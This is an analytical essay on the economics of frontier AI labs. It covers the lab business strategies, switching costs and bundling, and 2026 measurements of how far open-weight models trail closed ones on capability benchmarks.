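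Demand for Anthropic's models, at least, has grown faster than the cost of training. The company's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, and Nicolas puts it at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue therefore rose more than sevenfold, about twice the yearly growth in the cost of a training run. Anthropic may have taken some of this revenue from rivals, so the whole market probably grew more slowly.

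Korinek and Vipra compared AI with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until a shake-out left a few very profitable survivors. They saw an early sign of a shake-out in 2024, when larger companies in effect took over the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. But they also noted that Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and that prices at the time barely covered the cost of serving customers. High costs are a much bigger barrier to start-ups than to Musk, Google or Meta.

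### Closing the loop

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". A lab with better models than its rivals can use them in its research to finish the next model sooner, then use that model in the same way. Its lead grows with each new model, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

Anthropic has built its strategy around this idea. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in the company's October 26 prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over the work of building better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

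Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI could take over model development in steps. From 2023 to 2025, chatbots wrote short pieces of code for the company's staff, and after that agents wrote whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last step, which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves. The company said in June 2026 that it had not yet reached this step (Fortune, 2026).

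Using AI to speed up AI research protects a leader only if the leader gains more from it than its rivals do. Suppose the leader is six months of research ahead. If AI doubles the speed of research at every lab, a follower can do that work in three months. The time lag halves, but the difference in quality stays the same, and so does the premium the leader can charge. When followers catch up faster, it is therefore weak evidence that the leader's advantage is shrinking.

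Now suppose AI doubles the leader's speed but increases the follower's speed by only 50%. In a year, the leader does work that used to take 24 months and the follower does work that used to take 18, so the lead grows from six months' worth of research at the old pace to twelve.

A leader does have some head start, because it can use a model internally before the model goes on sale and rivals' researchers can use it too. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a gap of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

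Rivals are also trying to build AI that improves itself. Peterson cites OpenAI's stated goal of creating an automated AI researcher. OpenAI sponsored a conference on self-improvement that researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million to pursue self-improving AI.

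The same article reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. This speeds up only part of research, because researchers also have to choose what to try and wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. If writing code had taken up 40% of research time, and Claude now did 80% of that work instantly, research would still take 68% as long as before. The lab would be about 47% faster, a large gain, but rivals could match it with their own coding agents.

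So far the leading labs don't seem to be pulling away. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found no visible tendency for closed models to widen their lead over open-weight ones. A slowdown in AI development could also delay the loop. Fortune reports that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-resourced labs in different countries agreed to the same conditions, though Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own.

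### Buying the lead again

Without a feedback loop that favours the leader, a lab has to pay to develop a better model every few months to keep its lead. Suppose it earns a premium of $1 per task on 500 million tasks a month, and followers match each of its models after four months. If it always has a better model ready by then, it keeps the premium, and each model earns $2 billion from it. If followers need only two months, each model earns $1 billion. A model that costs $1.5 billion to develop is therefore profitable only in the first case, although customers pay the same premium in both.

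The lab also has to keep its lead. If it releases six models a year and has a 95% chance of staying ahead each time, its chance of leading without a break for ten years is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Ten years is a reasonable period to consider. Peterson calculated the cash flows needed to justify the prices investors paid for OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026, and in his main scenario about three quarters of the value came from cash flows after the tenth year.

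A lab may not need an unbroken lead, and few investors can be counting on one. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models weakened relative to rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, although that was slow for Anthropic. Model quality may not explain the whole slowdown, since Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention.

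That quarter fits a milder version of the view, in which a lab stays near the front and leads some of the time. But then something else has to keep its customers from leaving while a rival is ahead, such as switching costs, personal taste or the rival's lack of capacity.

Kedrosky found that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. This also seems to support the view, because it shows that customers move to new models quickly. But it doesn't show that they would pay more for them, since a customer will also upgrade if the new model costs the same as the old one.

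### Tasks that need no better model

For many tasks, the most a model can do is succeed 100% of the time, so the leader's premium can't exceed V × (1 − b), where V is the value of the task and b is the follower's success rate. When the follower succeeds 80% of the time on a $10 task, even a perfect model can earn a premium of only $2. When the follower reaches 98%, the limit is 20 cents. The leader can't raise this limit by improving its model. It has to find new tasks at which the follower still fails, so the view depends on Lambert being right that closed models will keep making such tasks possible.

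Simple work reaches this point early. If sorting an invoice correctly is worth 5 cents and the follower's model is right 99.5% of the time, a perfect model is worth only a fortieth of a cent more per invoice. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open-weight model once it is good enough and never replace it. Those companies are no longer looking for higher quality, so a lab won't win them back with a better frontier model.

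Programming matters most here because Anthropic earns so much from it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo thought a lab might learn enough from programmers to stay ahead, but Lambert singles out coding as the area where he expects open-weight models to stay close, because so much code is public and software can check automatically whether a program works. These checks also make it cheap to retry a failed task, which reduces what customers should pay for a more reliable model. But a mistake in a large program may pass every test and cause trouble months later, and customers may pay a lot to avoid that.

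Nicolas takes the price gap on OpenRouter as proof that customers still want the best models. Closed models there cost 6.2 times as much per token as open-weight ones in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. But prices fell so much that the gap in dollars shrank by about half, from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents. The quality-ladder premium is a difference in dollars, so a rising ratio doesn't show that it has grown.

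*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) predicts that frontier models will end up like luxury cars. They would remain better and could remain profitable, but only the minority of customers who do difficult scientific work, run demanding agents or face high stakes would pay for them. Open-weight models would handle routine coding, searching and drafting at prices the frontier labs couldn't match. A lab could do well in the premium market if it had built for a market of that size, but the paper warns that investors are financing data centres as though the premium market were as large as the mass market.

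## The view that labs will earn from products even if models become cheap

In March 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the website. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he predicted that all but the most advanced models would quickly become commodities. He compared AI with the transistor, which is cheap and found in everything but sets no company apart. He hoped to build three or four products as big as ChatGPT, sell them in one subscription, and let customers sign in to other companies' services with their personalized assistant.

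Altman still expected the best research and the cheapest computing to be worth something. Thompson made the case for products more bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026). He thinks that once computing is no longer scarce, the most valuable thing to own will be the "user touchpoint", the app in which people do their work. A lab that supplies a model to somebody else's app doesn't own that touchpoint, so he expects the labs to try to replace software companies.

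Narayanan and Kapur compare the labs with sellers of business software, who have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Another copy of a program costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the program stays useful for years. IBM successfully moved into services when hardware became a commodity, but telecom companies tried to sell more than connections and failed. A lab that moves into software still pays for chips every time a customer uses its product, and its models become outdated quickly. Making it hard for customers to leave is the software companies' advantage that a lab can most easily copy.

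### Tunguz's advice to the labs

In October 2026, Tunguz advised labs to sell other companies' models alongside their own. OpenAI had announced a partnership with the hosting company Baseten to resell open-weight models, and Elon Musk had said that the Grok assistant would use whichever model was best for a task. If a host charges $2 a batch and gives the lab a fifth of that, the lab earns 40 cents without running the model itself. But the host will only pay for customers it couldn't have reached on its own.

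Tunguz therefore also advises labs to control the interface. He says they should build harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions), give them short, memorable names, and put the best available models in them so that users have no reason to leave. Finally, he advises labs to record which models handle which tasks well. A lab that routes requests among many models collects this information and can use it to train its next model.

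He credits price cuts and reselling for OpenAI's rise to about $70 billion of annualised revenue, close behind Anthropic. But customers who came for the price cuts may leave when a rival makes bigger ones, so the advice only works if something keeps them from leaving.

### Switching costs and the bargain that comes first

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines a switching cost as arising whenever a customer makes an investment in one seller that it would have to repeat with another. For a ChatGPT user, this could be years of stored conversations, which is why Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, calls memory OpenAI's "real moat". A company may have uploaded its documents, written custom instructions and signed a contract for several years. Narayanan and Kapur add that people become attached to a model's personality. OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o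 after users protested its removal. This attachment helps a lab keep customers but makes it harder to move them to a new model.

Suppose labs A and B sell identical models that cost each lab $2 a batch to serve. A customer buys one batch this year and one next year, and switching labs in between costs the customer $3. Neither lab can promise its future price. If the customer buys from A this year, A can charge almost $5 next year and earn almost $3, because B won't charge less than $2 and the customer would have to pay another $3 to switch.

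Both labs can foresee that a new customer will be worth $3 next year, so each will accept a loss of up to $3 this year to win one. They bid the price down to minus $1, so the winner pays the customer $1 to use its model.

| | No switching cost | Switching cost of $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price this year | $2 | −$1 |
| Price next year | $2 | $5 |
| Customer pays in total | $4 | $4 |
| Lab's profit | $0 | $0 |

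If c is the cost of serving a customer and s is the switching cost, the lab charges c − s in the first year and c + s in the second, ignoring interest. The first-year discount cancels out the second-year profit. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

Sellers do better in most of the theoretical models he surveyed. Customers who expect a high price later respond less to a discount now, so labs have less reason to offer one. Sellers also concentrate on charging their existing customers and compete less for each other's. In the example, a lab would probably not charge less than zero. At a price of zero, it would lose $2 in the first year and earn $3 in the second, keeping $1 unless it spent that dollar on advertising or free extras to attract the customer.

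The example also assumes that a lab can charge new and old customers different prices. A lab with one public price list has to choose between a high price for customers who can't easily leave and a low one to attract new customers. The incentive to charge a high price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect, is strongest for the firm with the most customers, and its high price leaves room for newcomers. While the market is growing fast, though, new customers matter more, so even a large lab has good reason to keep its price low. In some later models, switching costs reduce prices in the long run, and Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets.

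Labs do seem to be offering bargains. According to Thompson in Stratechery, SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 plan provided $8,000 worth of tokens from Claude or $14,000 worth from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Those figures overstate the labs' losses because they value the tokens at the labs' own prices, and few subscribers will use the full amount. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) worry that large incumbents and their partners could use aggressive pricing to lock business customers into their applications, so that customers would stay even after models became commodities and better alternatives appeared.

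This strategy fails if customers refuse to commit to one supplier. *Contested Ground* (2025), a report by the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that businesses were using several suppliers at once, probably to avoid being locked in as they had been with earlier technologies. A customer that already runs models from two suppliers can move a task between them at almost no cost.

Large companies also want a way to switch providers before they sign a contract. Labs have a reason to resist. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that dominant firms often earn more when their products don't work with their rivals'. A lab that wanted to keep its customers could make it hard to export the memory its products store.

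### Learning from use

Evans describes memory as "stickiness, not a network effect", because it ties one user to ChatGPT without improving it for anyone else. A lab could create a network effect by training its next model on records of what people asked for and whether the result worked. Each customer would then make the product a little better for all the others, and the better product would attract more customers, who would supply more data.

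Thompson thinks this is a major reason for the cheap subscriptions. Labs increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Labs can invent some of these tasks, but Thompson thinks real use is a better source. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all usage data for 30 days, including data it had promised business customers it wouldn't keep. Anthropic said this would help it stop people from getting around the model's safeguards and that it wouldn't train on the data. Thompson suspects it eventually will.

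The value of a lead in users depends on what the lab is trying to learn. If it wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer, 10,000 ratings will measure the split to within about one percentage point, and a million will measure it to within about a tenth of a point. The extra precision is of almost no use to the lab. A larger lead helps more with rare tasks. If one user in 100,000 asks about a particular kind of tax dispute, a lab with a million users sees ten examples and a lab with a billion sees 10,000.

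*Contested Ground* concluded in 2025 that the strong feedback loops of search engines and social media were largely absent from generative AI. Agents have become much more common since then, and they leave much better records of whether a task succeeded. Evans also doubts the value of ChatGPT's data, because 80% of its users may open it a couple of times a week at most.

The most useful data often belongs to customers who won't share it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of machine-tool makers, who keep full control of their data and so keep what they learn from it. Nadella wants every company to do the same. But Thompson points out that a company that shares its data may get better results than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapur think a lab might need only one willing customer in each industry to get started. Companies could end up sharing data to avoid falling behind, even if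 they would all prefer that nobody did. The lab would still have to stop rivals from training on the improved model's answers.

### Selling products in a bundle

Altman's single subscription could bring in more money than separate products even if it made none of them better. Suppose a lab sells an assistant and a video generator, and a lawyer and a film-maker would pay these amounts for a month's use:

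| | Assistant | Video generator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $20 | $8 | $28 |
| Film-maker | $8 | $20 | $28 |

If the lab sells the products separately, the best price for each is $20. It sells one of each and takes in $40. At $8 it would sell two of each but take in only $32. If it sells both together for $28, the lawyer and the film-maker both buy, and it takes in $56. Both value the pair at $28 even though they value each product differently, so one price can collect everything they are willing to pay.

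The gain from bundling disappears if one customer values both products more than the other does. If the lawyer valued each product at $20 and the film-maker valued each at $8, the lab would take in at most $40 with or without the bundle.

The gain from bundling also shrinks when products are expensive to serve. Suppose each product costs the lab $10 per customer. Selling the products separately earns a profit of $20, while selling the bundle earns only $16, because the lab spends $10 to give the lawyer a video generator worth $8 to her. In this example, bundling is more profitable only if each product costs less than $8 per customer to serve. Software companies rarely face this problem. A lab can avoid some of the cost if customers seldom use the product they value less, but a few heavy users could make the bundle unprofitable.

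Cheap rivals are a bigger threat. Say another company offers an equally good video generator for $2. Now the lawyer will pay no more than $22 for the bundle and the film-maker no more than $10. Ignoring serving costs, the lab can take in at most $22 from the bundle, less than the roughly $24 it would get by selling the products separately and matching the rival's price. Bundling doesn't make customers pay more for things they can get cheaply elsewhere, so a wide range of products helps a lab only if several of them are hard to replace.

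### Designing the model and the harness together

An agent needs a harness as well as a model. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), Thompson argues that agents work best when one company designs both. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with little fanfare on November 24, 2025. In December, Claude Code running the same model suddenly seemed able to do things it couldn't do before, which Thompson credits to changes in the harness.

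He draws on a general rule that parts a manufacturer can easily swap become commodities, while a company that makes closely integrated parts can charge more, as Apple does with its hardware and software. If a model works much better inside its owner's harness, customers can't replace the model alone. They have to compare whole agents, and a cheap model with a mediocre harness may be a poor substitute.

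Microsoft is Thompson's main example. It had planned to treat models as interchangeable, but in March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, which he describes as essentially a business version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Copilot Cowork depends on a particular combination of model and harness, unlike Microsoft's earlier chatbot.

This is decent evidence that the combination mattered in early 2026, but not that it always will. The improvement in Claude Code is also weak evidence of how well its harness would have run another lab's model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which Thompson considers similarly capable, on December 18. Joint design may keep out start-ups and open-weight models, but it doesn't stop two labs with good agents from undercutting each other.

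The advantage would disappear if independent harnesses worked just as well with any good model. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* recommends building products this way, much as Nadella does. For example, a security company that has dealt with 10,000 real incidents could change models without losing what it had learned, because that knowledge would be in its own harness and data. Madrona also cites a reason for customers to insist on a replaceable model: on June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for all its customers to comply with a US government order. Madrona is a venture capital firm, and the start-ups it hopes to fund would benefit from interchangeable models.

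### Competing with one's own customers

A lab that sells both models and apps will compete with some of the companies that buy its models. Cursor, a programming app built largely on Anthropic's models, was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that a year later Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares.

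The lab can also cut off a competitor's access to its models. Anthropic did this to Windsurf, another programming app, in April 2025, when OpenAI was close to buying it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service", which could cover almost any app in a market that Anthropic decides to enter. Google and OpenAI forbid only the development of competing models. Anthropic also forbids resale without its approval, so a lab that follows Tunguz's advice may be able to resell open-weight models but not those of its strongest rivals.

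Cutting off a customer is expensive. Suppose a lab earns $3 on each batch it sells to an app maker and $8 on each batch used in its own app. If it stops supplying the app maker, it loses the $3 for certain and comes out ahead only if more than three eighths of the app maker's users move to its own app. Most might stay if the app maker can get an equally good model elsewhere. Brookings thinks such refusals might well fail because OpenAI and Google had comparable programming models in early 2026 and Chinese developers offered cheap open-weight ones. Refusals would work better if all the leading labs refused at once and the open-weight models weren't good enough.

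Even a lab that stays out of its customers' markets has an interest in how they compete. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled one lab that supplies two firms, such as the legal technology companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters. Each firm pays the lab to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on the firm's own data. It then pays again each time a customer uses the result. Demand for firm 1's product is

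d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where p is a firm's price, q is its product's quality, and θₚ and θ_q measure how readily customers move to the other firm for a better price or better quality. If θₚ is 2 and firm 1 raises its price by 0.1, its sales fall by 0.3. Firm 2 picks up 0.2 of that, and the remaining 0.1 disappears from the market.

In this model, stronger competition on quality always raises the lab's profit because both firms buy more fine-tuning. Lower prices attract more users, who generate more requests for the lab to bill. But they also leave the firms with less to gain from a better product, so the firms buy less fine-tuning and quality suffers. A price war between the firms therefore lowers the lab's profit if competition on quality is already intense, and raises it otherwise.

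In the model, the lab has no rivals and answers requests at no cost, so the results probably overstate what a lab would gain from busier customers. If competition between labs had already pushed the price of using an AI model down to cost, extra requests would earn the lab no profit. The lab in the model also doesn't sell its own app. In practice, a firm that expects a lab to enter its market has less reason to spend money adapting that lab's AI model.

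Thompson predicts that Anthropic will restrict its API and offer more of its models' abilities through its own products. Narayanan and Kapur report that Lambert expects labs to let their API businesses decline.

### Incumbents with more users

If products and customers matter more than models, the companies that already have products and customers may need a lab only as a supplier, or not at all. Horace Dediu, an analyst whom Thompson quotes but disagrees with, makes this case for Apple. Apple licenses Gemini from Google for about $1 billion a year instead of spending $100 billion on its own model, and Dediu says it can change suppliers if a better model appears.

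Microsoft and Google can put AI into software that businesses already buy. Narayanan and Kapur observe that Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Gemini in Google Workspace can seem to cost the customer nothing extra. The seller only has to add them to a contract that is up for renewal, while OpenAI or Anthropic has to persuade the same company to approve a new expense. Customers already find Microsoft's and Google's products hard to replace, so a free open-weight model might be enough to supply the AI in the bundle.

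Thompson replies that Microsoft tried to rely on interchangeable models and ended up needing Anthropic. Microsoft sells Copilot Cowork in a package that costs $99 per employee per month, twice the price of its previous top package. Anthropic's share of the extra $50 or so depends on what Microsoft would lose by using another model. Microsoft could pay Anthropic little more than the cost of serving its model if a cheaper one ran the agent just as well, but Anthropic could ask for most of the $50 if none came close. Thompson concedes that ordinary consumers might not care much about agents, so Apple may have less to worry about.

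Of the frontier labs, Google DeepMind has the most to gain from this strategy, because its parent company already owns a strong model and products that billions of people use. But in March 2026, Thompson thought Google had yet to release a compelling harness. ChatGPT's large audience gives OpenAI some of the same advantages with consumers. Anthropic has no office suite and a smaller audience, so it depends more on businesses finding its agents hard to replace.

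## How far rivals lag behind the best models

A lab can charge extra for the best model, or use it to win customers for a product, only until a rival catches up. The capability lag is the time between the leader's model reaching a score and a follower's model matching it. Most estimates made in 2026 put the lag for the best open-weight models at between two and nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers tested different things and measured the lag in different ways.

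### Four measurements

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Few models have results for every test, so Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap in scores averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

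The estimated lag depends a lot on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can meet that standard even if its best estimate is a few points lower, and this is more likely when its score is uncertain. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the lag rose to six months.

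Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, shows how the stricter rule works. It scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on November 18, 2025 and scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it came out. No better open-weight model appeared before Epoch's study ended, so the lag grew daily and passed six months.

Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes almost seven months, which is closer to the six-month figure than the four-month one. The four-month figure is how far back one has to go to find a leading closed model whose advantage over today's best open-weight model is too small to detect reliably.

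In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to keep scores comparable over time. He counted the days from when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, when it scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

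The lag on release day is always shorter than the average lag. Suppose a new open-weight model arrives every 60 days, each 64 days behind the best models. The lag grows from 64 days to 124 between releases, so the average is 94. Comparing Raschka's 64 days with Epoch's four months would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

Cloutier and colleagues measured the time from a lab's release of an important closed model until an open-weight model scored higher. They used different tests for each of their three eras, because a test that separates the best models in one year is usually too easy two years later.

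| Era | What the tests covered | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | School mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | Competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Programming, web research, office work | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
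| Agents | Same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Catch-up times do fall, but the reported halving depends on which model marks the start of the third era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and if the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by only about 30%. Much of the earlier improvement also happened within the first era. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 came within two points of it (94.1 against 95.5) about seven and a half months later. That was less than half the catch-up time for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 17 months.

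Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best models. It fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times skilled people on each task and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

The horizon of closed models has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model's horizon is 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model's (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model on the trend would have had a horizon of about seven hours.

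Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of less than eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. On a four-hour task, both kinds of model would usually succeed, but the closed one would fail less often.

### Why the answers differ

Developers can study public tests and train their models on similar problems, which raises the models' scores more than it improves their work for customers. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions. Lambert reports that users complained of such training when Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, although some of the model's odd behaviour may have come from technical faults.

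Closed models don't always lead on tests with private questions, though. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 53% and took first place on one such test, AutomationBench-AA, which covers automating office work, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Epoch and Raschka also compare only models that people outside the lab can use. A closed lab may have reached the same score months earlier with an unreleased model, but it can't charge customers for that model before releasing it.

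An index also averages different skills. On one index, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. On the Progress Index, Raschka put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind the leading closed models when its weights came out. Both results can be right because the indexes contain different tests. Cloutier and his colleagues still use Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because they prefer Anthropic's products and partly because they don't think tests are a perfect guide to real work.

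The individual scores behind such averages are very uneven. Mozilla collected these results, most of which came from the developers themselves:

| Skill | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by typing commands (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
| Harder software engineering (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |

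Kimi K3 also took first place in a contest where developers judged website code without knowing which model had written it. But on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as reports and analyses, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons. A law firm that searches long files could therefore have a very good reason to pay for a closed model, even if a company that builds websites might see none. Lambert has decided not to average results across tests when he presents his own institute's models, because an average can hide one very different score.

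The lag also depends on how recently the leading labs developed the ability being tested. Cloutier and his colleagues put the best open-weight model 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the early scaling era. Open-weight developers closed that gap by July 2024, but seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, which could reason through much harder problems and opened a new gap of 12 points. Although open-weight models had caught up on the old tests, customers who wanted the new kind of reasoning had to pay OpenAI or wait.

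Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is two or three months longer than Epoch's average for all skills. Epoch found a similar lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model lagged further behind on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

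If small differences in reliability add up over many steps, as in the 50-step example earlier, we would expect a longer lag on longer tasks. But AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security knowledge or because it lost track of the task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

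AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 was comparable to models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had ever seen. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

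### The forecast that the lag would reach zero

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, examined a chart that was circulating on social media (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The chart showed that the lag on the Intelligence Index, another measure from Artificial Analysis, had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026.

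He didn't trust the trend line, so he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests. The average lag across them was just under five months and barely changed over the period. Much of the improvement on the headline index had come from programming, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

The headline forecast that the lag would be zero on December 3 was wrong, although it had looked plausible for a few weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in April, and by July Kimi K3 was 3 points behind. But the closed labs kept releasing better models. Raschka put the lag on December 3 at 93 days. He used the Progress Index, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast, but closed models were still ahead on the Intelligence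 Index too. Dborin's forecast of a constant five-month lag came closer, although five months was too long for the Progress Index.

His 18 tests also help explain why the straight line failed. A lag that has fallen from 15 months to one can't fall by another 14, so programming could not keep lowering the average at the same rate. Overtaking also differs from catching up, because a follower can close most of a gap by copying published methods and training on the leader's outputs, but it can't learn from these how to build a better model than the leader's.

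Mozilla found that the time horizon of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, by the summer of 2027. But such rates can change suddenly. On Epoch's index, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

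### The distance among closed models

A frontier lab can also lose customers to other closed labs, whose models are much closer to the best model than open-weight models are. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

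These numbers make the lead look shorter than it was, because a lab often replaced its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, but OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row because its o1 model led next. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 until at least June 2026. Many of these leads were too small to be statistically significant, and the rankings can change when Epoch adds new tests and recalculates the scores.

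Even so, leading this index was not enough to keep business customers from choosing a rival. OpenAI led it for most of the period in which Anthropic's sales grew fastest. Similarly, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on tests by Cloutier and his colleagues, but most experts they cite date the start of the agent era from Opus 4.5, because people found it more reliable and Anthropic had built a better harness for it.

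Closed labs are not all equally close to the front, either. Epoch's scores in June 2026 show two leaders and a long tail:

| Model | Developer | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 161.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 161.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 155.1 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | 154.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 152.7 |
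| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | Closed | 148.9 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores differed by far less than the uncertainty in either. Google's model was about 6 points behind them, or roughly five months at the index's usual pace, and closer to the best open-weight model than to the leaders. Google and Meta could therefore expect competition from open-weight models much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic.

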